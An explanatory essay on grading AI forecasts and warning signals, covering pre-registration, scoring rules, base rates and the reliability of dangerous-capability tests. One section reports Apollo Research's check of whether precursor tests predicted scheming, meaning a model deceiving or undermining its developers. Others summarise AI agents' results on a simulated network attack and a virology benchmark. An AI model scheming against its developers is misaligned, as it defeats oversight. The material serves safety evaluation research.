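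Writing down the failure rule also lets the forecaster work out how strong the test is. Suppose four developers reach the level and four don't. If the level means nothing and each developer has a 40% chance, the claim will succeed about 14% of the time. If the forecast is exactly right, it will succeed about 55% of the time. Success is about four times as likely if the claim is true, which makes it useful evidence but far from proof. Failure is about half as likely if the claim is true, so it wouldn't refute the claim either. The calculation overstates the test's strength because it treats the developers' results as independent, when developers copy each other's methods. A forecaster who does this calculation in December 2026 can still add more developers or a second benchmark.

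### How dated predictions have been graded

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains dated, numerical predictions about AI progress. Its authors graded their own 2025 predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.

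Some of the grades are easy to check. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. The leading company's annualised revenue was $18 billion in the scenario, while OpenAI's was about $20 billion. The scenario's $500 billion valuation was predicted for June and reached in October.

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Grouping them by category first gives between 58% and 66%. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, mainly because seven of them concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The graders preferred grouping because they consider computing power a less direct sign of progress. Their reason is sensible, and the method gave the less flattering result, but registering it in April 2025 would have settled the choice before the results were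 known.

Progress on METR's time horizon at 80% success was 0.66 times as fast as the published forecast graph showed, but that graph contained an error. Measured against a central forecast from the model that the graph was meant to show, progress was slightly faster than predicted, at 1.04 times the pace. A strict judge would use the published graph, since readers had no other prediction to rely on. The corrected curve is more useful for deciding whether to trust the underlying model.

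The hardest item to grade was "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up AI research. After the scenario came out, METR reported a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, and their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for its start. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project said the original starting estimate had been too high. In a similar reply to a review by Second Thoughts, it attributed the low grade mostly to this correction and much less to slow growth. An outside judge could hardly have settled the matter, because the indicator was the forecasters' own estimate.

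In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the overall figure from 65% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and how they are averaged. The new grading leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, which probably raises the average. It also leaves out the predictions about computing power for late 2025, which probably lowers the average because most of that growth was on schedule. The new figure therefore isn't directly comparable with the old one.

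Their least accurate prediction was about a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI. They now wonder whether they chose the wrong survey, since AI seems much more prominent than a year ago. They may be right, but the fair thing is to keep the bad grade on the old measure and start a new measure from today.

Ajeya Cotra also graded her own forecasts, with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. In January 2026 she chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about 20% for each harder one. Her post on Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the status of the tasks on 13 August.

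| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | close | Make a longer film of festival standard | not done |
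| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as a named classic | not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | Write a paper that a top journal could publish | ambiguous |

Cotra at first thought that AI had clearly managed the last task. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions in the preceding months, and software had verified the proofs. But several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. She decided that the prediction had been "beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics when she wrote it. Another judge who had only the wording could reasonably have ruled that no AI had done the task.

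Requiring a journal to accept the paper would be clearer, but review can take longer than the year allowed. A better version of the prediction might name three mathematicians to judge a paper that no human had edited, and set a date for their decision.

The birthday party raised a different problem. Fable thought an AI had probably organised one without anybody documenting it, while Sol thought the task had not been done yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but recorded the result as unclear. A rule that undocumented events don't count would have settled the question.

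She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. This may be correct, but she graded the forecasts in August, after a run of striking mathematics news. Someone who grades early when progress looks fast, and waits when it looks slow, will tend to find that progress is fast. The eight items that are not clearly done may still be done by December, so a fair comparison with her 80% and 20% figures has to wait until then.

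### Objections and replies

A pre-registered result may still be fragile. An example comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which studies what AI services cost at a constant level of capability. Zhu measured the price per token and the price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Zhu registered the analysis after collecting the data but before estimating anything.

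The method fits a regression to a window of several months of prices, keeps the estimated change between the last two months, then moves the window forward a month and repeats. The researcher can choose the window's length. A longer window needs more months of data before it gives its first estimate, and the data on tokens per task covered only 17 months. Zhu stated beforehand that the window would be the longest one that left the two price series at least 12 monthly points in common. This rule gave a window of seven months.

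In the first version of the paper, with seven-month windows, the price per token fell by about 40% a year while the price per task stopped falling. The central estimate for the task price was a rise of 60% a year, with an interval from a 36% fall to a quadrupling. With 13-month windows, the task price instead fell faster than the token price. Zhu reported this reversal but didn't count it as evidence because it rested on only five monthly changes.

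The rule kept Zhu from picking the window with the more interesting answer. But it couldn't show that seven months was the right length, because a minimum number of points only ensures enough data to fit. The best reply to the objection is to register a main analysis and a set of alternatives, and report them all. Zhu did this for the price per token. In a revised version, the 15 registered analyses range from a rise of about 10% a year to a fall of 59%, though the two that show a rise cover only the first seven months of 2026. A reader who sees the whole range won't put too much trust in any one result.

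Zhu also overrode a rule fixed in advance, which required keeping the data for August 2026. Most of that month's prices came from a new source, and 286 of July's 295 price listings had no match in August. Zhu reported the rule's result but dropped the month, which changed the main estimate of the yearly fall from 52% to 40%, and published both figures. Pre-registration allows such departures if readers can see them.

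Benchmarks sometimes become obsolete before the outcome is due. AI Futures Project had registered no predictions for most of the benchmarks it now considers important, because they didn't exist when it wrote the scenario. Short prediction windows help, as does naming a successor test in advance, with a rule for converting old scores into new ones. The rule has to preserve distances between models as well as their order. When Zhu left out six benchmarks with suspect scores, the ranking of models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall in prices shrank from about 40% to 29% in the revised version. If no successor exists, the registration should end in "no result", so that the forecaster can't choose a replacement that agrees with the prediction.

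Registration also does little good if people register many claims and publicise only the successes, some of which will be due to luck. Common registration services make this easy because they let authors keep a registration private until they choose to release it. The remedy is to make registrations public from the start, number them, and publish every verdict on a date fixed in advance. Cotra's ten forecasts appeared together in one post, so readers would have noticed if she had graded only the ones about mathematics. Some journals go further and accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result.

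Registration allows exploratory work, which answers the last objection, that nobody finds a new signal without exploring. Jaffe and Sherburn could not have registered the break of December 2025 before they had seen it, but they could now register the new doubling time as a forecast for later models. One of the doctoral students in Hofman and colleagues' study worried that he could never have registered his earlier work on language models, until he realised that it had been exploratory and didn't need registering.

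Even when everybody follows the rules, predictions remain biased toward tasks that are easy to specify. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly for this reason, and that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Developers can train models on anything a computer can score, so the clearest indicators may rise faster than the abilities people care about. A registry of precise benchmark thresholds could therefore have an excellent record and still make progress look faster than it is. Forecasters can reduce the bias by including outcomes that are harder to specify, such as the wedding, and paying a panel to judge them.

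## Scoring signals against base rates

A forecaster or warning signal shows skill only by doing better than a simple forecast on the same events. A prediction can be precise, registered in advance and correct without meeting that standard. Someone who predicts every January that no earthquake above magnitude 9.3 will strike that year will be right almost every time without knowing anything about earthquakes.

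### Scoring a probability

In symbols, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y the outcome (1 or 0), and lower scores are better. Suppose an event happens in 10% of cases and a forecaster always says 10%. The score is 0.9² = 0.81 when the event happens and 0.1² = 0.01 when it doesn't, so the expected score is

0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

For any base rate b, always forecasting b gives an expected score of b(1 − b). The skill score is the share of that error that another forecaster removes:

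skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference forecast's score).

A forecaster who averages 0.07 on these events has a skill score of 1 − 0.07/0.09, or 22%. A score of zero means the forecaster did no better than the reference forecast, and a negative score means they did worse.

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's true probability is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. Counting how many forecasts fell on the right side of 50% doesn't have this property, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

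The logarithmic score is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Scores closer to zero are better. It differs most from the Brier score on events that forecasters thought very unlikely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier contests. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts gave an 8.6% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Brier scores are 0.84 and 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The logarithmic scores are −2.5 and −3.8, a gap that reflects the nearly fourfold difference in probability. A forecast of 0% would have received an infinite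 penalty, so under this rule a single wrong ruling by the judge can ruin a forecaster's record.

Calibration is a third common measure. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 30% happen about 30% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of this measure with a papal conclave. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about them. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is badly calibrated, because one front-runner in five wins instead of one in ten, but has a better (lower) average Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099. That is a skill score of 14%.

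Brier scores can also mislead when a set of questions mixes common and rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who answers the rare-event questions perfectly and gives the base rate for the others averages about 0.125. A second forecaster, who gives the base rate for rare events but cuts the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and looks better. Calculating skill separately for each group and averaging the results reverses the order, giving the first forecaster 50% and the second 20%. This matters for AI risk because the rare events are often the important ones.

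### Why a continued trend is hard to beat

Any skill score depends on the reference forecast. ForecastBench, a test of AI models as forecasters, now reports a score on which always guessing coin-flip odds earns 50%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. For rare events, a coin flip is very easy to beat. Someone who always gives 5% to events with a 5% base rate has a skill score of 81% against a coin flip and zero against the base rate.

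In AI, even the historical frequency is often too easy a baseline to beat, because most of the measured series keep rising. Before 2026, no model had scored 160 on the ECI, so the past frequency was zero. But even at the old pace of 8 points a year, the frontier would have reached 160 by the end of 2026.

The five models that set ECI records between February and September 2026 show how much the choice of reference matters. The forecast at the old pace of 8 points a year had a root mean square error of 3.3 points, compared with 6.8 for a forecast of no change. Measured by squared error, the old pace therefore has a skill score of 76% against no change. But the forecast at 15 points a year had about a twentieth of the old pace's squared error, so the old pace has a large negative score against that reference. A forecaster could report the 76% without mentioning that a better simple forecast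 was available.

A trend is a hard baseline to beat because it already captures much of the information a signal could provide. If a benchmark score and a later outcome both rise with general progress, a forecaster can extend the two trends to predict both when the score will cross the threshold and when the outcome will occur. The threshold adds information only if it helps predict whether the outcome will come earlier or later than its trend implies.

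Forecasters often do no better than a simple extension of the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, 169 participants answered questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and 38 of the questions had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but they didn't beat the trend forecast. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favors simple algorithms, so the result may not apply to fast-changing series.

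### A threshold as an alarm

A threshold can be scored like an alarm, by counting its misses and false alarms. Suppose an alarm goes off before 80% of the events it is meant to predict, and also in 10% of the periods when no event follows. Events occur in 5% of periods. In 1,000 periods there will be about 50 events, and the alarm will catch 40 of them. It will also go off in 95 of the 950 quiet periods. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or 30%, are therefore right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

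P(event | alarm) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 30%.

The same alarm is worth much more when events are common.

| Base rate | Chance of an event after an alarm | Chance of an event without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

An alarm multiplies the odds of an event by 0.80/0.10 = 8 at every base rate. Two people who agree about the quality of an alarm can therefore still disagree after it goes off, if their initial estimates were 1% and 20%. For rare events, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few events. At a base rate of 5%, perfect detection would raise the probability of an event after an alarm from 30% to only 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 46%.

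An alarm that is usually wrong can still improve a forecast. Someone who forecasts 30% after an alarm and 1.2% otherwise has an expected Brier score of 0.038, compared with 0.0475 for always forecasting the 5% base rate, which gives a skill score of 20%. But someone who forecasts 100% after an alarm and 0% otherwise scores 0.105, more than twice as bad as the base rate. These scores don't determine whether a 30% chance is worth acting on, though for a dangerous capability it may well be.

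The invented claim about job postings from the first section looks less impressive when scored this way. In that example, a benchmark crossing has a 20% chance of happening, and postings have a 40% chance of falling after a crossing and a 15% chance without one. The threshold catches 40% of the falls, with a false-alarm rate of 15%. A crossing doubles the forecast from 20% to 40%, but the skill score is only 6%, because four times out of five there is no crossing and the forecast only drops from 20% to 15%.

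### What a few cases can show

Detection and false-alarm rates have to come from past cases, and most claimed thresholds in AI have very few. Suppose an alarm has gone off before all five events so far. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of that record is (1 − m)⁵. This chance is 5% when m is 45%, so at the 95% confidence level the record rules out only miss rates above 45%. The limit falls to 26% after ten events without a miss, 14% after twenty, and 5% after 59.

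A short perfect record is even less impressive if the indicator was picked from many candidates. An indicator that goes off at random half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of preceding all five events. Among 50 independent indicators of this kind, there is an 80% chance that at least one has a perfect record.

All these calculations treat the cases as independent, but models released in sequence aren't. A new model often builds on the developer's previous one, and rival developers copy each other's methods and use the same tests. Once the best score crosses a level, it usually stays there. If ten later models also score above the level and the predicted outcome then occurs, that counts as one successful prediction, because there was one crossing and one outcome.

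A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information correlated cases contain. If each pair among n cases has a correlation of r, their average is about as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, twenty models count for about two. Real correlations are probably higher between neighbouring releases than between distant ones, so the formula is only a guide.

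Forecasting questions have the same problem. Imagine ten questions about AI in 2027 that will all resolve "yes" if the faster ECI trend continues and "no" if it doesn't, with a 50% chance of each. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A bold one says 90% every time and scores either 0.01 or 0.81, for an expected score of 0.41. The bold forecaster is worse on average but has an even chance of winning, in which case all ten forecasts look excellent. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than accuracy. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, since adding more questions about the same period doesn't solve the problem.

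### Base rates from the history of technology

A base rate requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to compare with the new one. For the claim that AI is about to leap ahead of its trend, one candidate is the history of other technologies. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, examined that history in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

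AI Impacts measured the size of each discontinuity in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention now raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would normally have taken 100 years but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity substantial if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100. It called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

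Of 38 trends studied, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust discontinuities, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

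The 32% covers whatever stretch of each trend's history AI Impacts examined, from a few years to thousands, so a forecaster needs a rate per year or per new record. AI Impacts found that trends averaged 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, and that 1.4% of new data points were such discontinuities. For the ECI, where reasoning models set a record about every 53 days, the chance of one in the coming year would be 0.1% using the yearly rate and about 9% using the rate per data point.

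Neither figure is very useful for AI, because the definition doesn't suit a series that moves this fast. The ECI rises 15 points a year, so a large discontinuity would be a jump of about 1,500 points. The jump that came with reasoning models in September 2024 equaled about nine months of earlier progress, far short of even the 10-year minimum.

For claims about a change of pace, a more relevant finding is that 15 of the 38 trends in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of these, a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern is real, a jump makes faster progress afterwards more likely, and the ECI did rise faster after its jump in 2024.

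People could have predicted some jumps without a base rate. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting steadily faster, but this didn't affect the crossing record until one could fly the distance non-stop. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. Anyone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have predicted a jump in the record once range reached about 1,600 miles. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles, which have to travel very fast to cover the distance at all. In both cases the threshold had predictive value because of a known mechanism, and a count of past successes can't provide one.

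### Objections to these base rates

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so its sample probably contains too many of them. It gathered about ninety suggestions, some by offering a bounty and others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, then pursued the ones it could find data for. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that this probably skewed the sample heavily. The 32% is therefore best read as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

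Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He considered 12 of the discontinuities big (24% of the 50 technologies) and guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and robust, which gives 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure. Although his sample is better than AI Impacts', his measurements are worse because he mostly relied on Wikipedia articles and his own judgement. He also suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many.

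Readers of Sempere's post questioned how broad a category should be, since robotics includes many technologies and is more likely to contain a discontinuity than a narrow category such as condoms. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow categories and found big discontinuities in 24% of the categories in each group, although medium-sized ones were more common in the broad group.

They also disagreed about which metric should count. One reader argued that GPT-3 was a typical case of continuous progress, because its text prediction had improved in line with an existing scaling law. Another replied that a sudden gain in any strategically important ability would matter, even if text prediction improved smoothly. Jumps look common when those on any metric are counted, but using one fixed metric can miss the important ones.

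How far a data point seems to jump ahead of a trend depends as much on the curve chosen for the trend as on the metric. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But the growth in warship size was closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

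These choices affect the alarm calculation. An alarm that multiplies the odds by 8 raises Sempere's 8% to 41%, and AI Impacts' 32% to 79%. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complains that people use the label "outside view" for so many kinds of reasoning that it is easily abused. He would rather they name the method they used, such as counting how often similar events occurred in similar situations. Forecasters can also list two or three reasonable reference classes in advance and report the answer from each.

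### How accurate AI forecasts have been

Surveys provide a more direct record of how well people forecast AI. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports a survey in which the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes in Epoch AI's review.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
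|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
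| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks. On the four with percentage scores, their skill score against a no-change forecast is 91%. A no-change forecast was easy to beat, because almost everybody expected large gains, but the benchmarks were all less than a year old, so there was little trend to extrapolate instead.

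The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by coincidence. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 during the survey, with a reported score of about 25%. Epoch AI found that the median of responses submitted before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards about 10 points too high. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined median.

The 20-point miss on Cybench had several causes. The organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, because they didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45%. Even from 45%, the expected gain of 27 points would have given only 72%. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents gave and thought that many respondents had not extended existing trends. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

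Revenue was a bigger surprise. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct total was about $6.4 billion, so even threefold growth, the top of many respondents' estimates, would have brought revenue to only $19 billion, but it actually grew 4.8-fold. By contrast, respondents expected public concern to rise far more than it did.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, compared with 58% on revenue. The benchmark figures are only limited evidence of good calibration. More than 100 people answered each question, but they were all predicting the same outcome, so the figures depend on just five outcomes, and scores on these benchmarks tend to rise together.

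A few judging decisions can greatly change the survey's score on its risk questions. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Binksmith and colleagues had earlier expected to leave the third question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its categories. Without that question, the average is 0.14, a skill score of 44% against the same baseline.

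In the 2022 tournament, experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to four AI outcomes that occurred (three benchmark scores and the Olympiad result), and superforecasters assigned 9.7%. But both groups overestimated progress in carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

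More recent forecasts have also been too cautious. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives median answers of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and about 20 minutes short of the experts'.

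Extrapolating a simple trend would have given a higher forecast. Reaching 3.5 hours by the end of December implied a doubling time of about 210 days, longer than any of METR's three estimates. If the horizon at 80% success grows at the same rate as the horizon at 50%, METR's 196-day doubling time gives 3.7 hours and its 89-day one gives about 11 hours. The panel's median expert also didn't expect an 8-hour horizon until 2030, although the slowest of METR's trends would reach it in about 16 months.

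So far, accuracy on questions like these has been of little help in deciding whose longer-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later.

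The State of AI Report, which grades its own yearly predictions, has a longer record than either survey. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Half credit made far more difference in the latest round, when two hits, five partial hits and three misses gave 20% without it and 45% with it. Its editors say many misses came from getting the timing wrong. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the US–China trade war. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls.

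The editors say a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern specific, unlikely events. They are right, but their record doesn't include a better comparison. If each prediction had a 30% chance of coming true, 33 full hits would be well above the expected 21. If each had a 48% chance, 33 is about what someone with no special insight would get. Readers could tell these cases apart if the report gave a probability with each prediction and an outsider wrote down a base rate before the year began.

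## Whether warning tests predict dangerous capabilities

Nobody can score a forecast without an outcome to compare it with, and most claims about dangerous AI capabilities don't have one yet. For example, AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but there is no record of such attacks to check the tests against.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows how much worse this problem is for biology than for computer crime. It calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. For computer crime, breach reports and lists of known software flaws provide some evidence on all three. For biology, sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that all three numbers come from expert judgement, and no data exist to correct them. The paper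 bases its threshold for automated AI research on the measured pace of progress instead.

Safeguards make it even harder to tell whether a warning was correct. If a company sees a warning, adds safeguards and no harm follows, the warning may have been false or the safeguards may have worked. Companies also declare thresholds crossed as a precaution. Anthropic did this provisionally for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as highly capable in biology while saying it lacked "definitive evidence". Neither decision counts as a confirmed case of a dangerous capability.

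Researchers therefore measure stand-ins for the harm and test one link between scores and harm at a time. They can check whether results on an easier test predict results on a harder one, or whether a high score means people can do more in a laboratory with the model's help.

### Apollo Research's back-test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, checked whether its early tests predicted the results of its later ones. In May 2024 it built precursor tests, which are meant to detect the components of a capability before the full capability appears. These measured how well a model could reason about itself, and about what others know, while carrying out a task. In December 2024 it published tests for scheming, in which a model may deceive or undermine its developers or users to pursue a goal that conflicts with theirs.

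Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) compares the two sets on 22 models. Each model attempted every test 100 times, and each test had easy, medium and hard versions that differed in how much help the model got.

For each difficulty level, Apollo Research combined 10 thresholds on the precursor score with 10 on the scheming score, giving 100 pairs. A model counts as a miss if it stays below the precursor threshold but exceeds the scheming threshold, and as a false alarm if it exceeds the precursor threshold but stays below the scheming threshold. In this invented example, both thresholds are 0.3.

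| Model | Precursor score | Scheming score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | correctly no alarm |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | miss |
| C | 0.50 | 0.10 | false alarm |
| D | 0.60 | 0.45 | correct alarm |

Raising the scheming threshold to 0.5 removes the miss, but only because no model scores that high. The precursor test is no better than before, and it now gives a false alarm for model D. The real grid had the same weakness. Some pairs had few misses, but Apollo Research found that these were often almost trivially safe, and gave an example with a scheming threshold of 0.85. If hardly any model scores that high, few misses are possible.

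Pairs with equal thresholds are more informative. If the precursor abilities come first, every model should score at least as high on the precursor tests as on the scheming tests. With both thresholds at 0.3, any model below 0.3 on the precursor tests would also be below 0.3 on the scheming tests, so there would be no misses. But Apollo Research found misses for many pairs whose precursor threshold was equal to or higher than the scheming threshold. It considered the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

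Models mostly scored higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests at the easy and medium levels, as intended, but not at the hard level. The hard precursor tasks often depended on a single unexpected insight, such as noticing that something was altering the model's output. Even very capable models often missed it and scored zero, so a warning based on such a test would not trigger however high a model scored on scheming.

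Scores on the precursor tests correlated at 0.82 with a general measure of model ability, compared with 0.41 for the scheming tests. General ability accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the precursor scores and about a sixth of the variation in the scheming scores. One likely reason is that the scheming tests partly measure inclination, since a model that can scheme may not do so. A useful further check would be whether the precursor scores predict scheming better than general ability does.

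Apollo Research describes the analysis as a research note, less rigorous than a published paper, and thinks both sets of tests could be much better. Models from the same developer tend to score alike, so the 22 models provide fewer than 22 independent cases. The comparison also can't show how many months' warning a precursor would give, because Apollo Research ran both sets of tests on the same models.

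Other precursor tests may work better, but Apollo Research had based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o on these. It now recommends measuring the dangerous capability directly wherever possible.

Direct measurement is easier for hacking than for biology. In one test used by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues collected the results for models that each had a budget of 100 million tokens.

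| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps rose before any model completed the attack, so partial progress gave some warning. Anterola and colleagues propose the first full completion as an action threshold. They say the models that never completed the attack have success rates below 5%, but ten failed runs are too few to establish that. A model that succeeds 20% of the time, GPT-5.5's rate in this test, would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time. The date of the first completion therefore depends partly on how many runs the testers make.

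### The virology benchmark

No biological test covers the whole process in the same way. The best-known indicator is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the research, reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions. Experts then answered questions from their own specialities that they had not written or reviewed. GPT-4o outscored 53% of them, o1 89%, and o3 95%. Anterola and colleagues put the experts' score at about 22% and GPT-5.5's at about 52%.

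VCT scores can be based on different sets of questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions but reports results only for the 107 without images. A 50% threshold on one set may not mean the same thing on another.

The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that the test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. AI Frontiers draws the much stronger conclusion that public access to virologist-level chatbots raises the risk by orders of magnitude because hundreds of millions of people can use them. That conclusion assumes that people with little training can turn good answers into successful laboratory work.

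Even then, help with one part of a project may do little for the whole. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each necessary stage, as with the steps of a long software task. If three stages have chances of 50%, 10% and 10%, the overall chance is 0.5%, and perfect help with the first stage only doubles it to 1%. Anterola and colleagues think AI has so far helped most with the stages that depend on information. They warn that laboratory automation and specialised design tools are weakening the practical barriers at other stages, which may not offer protection for long.

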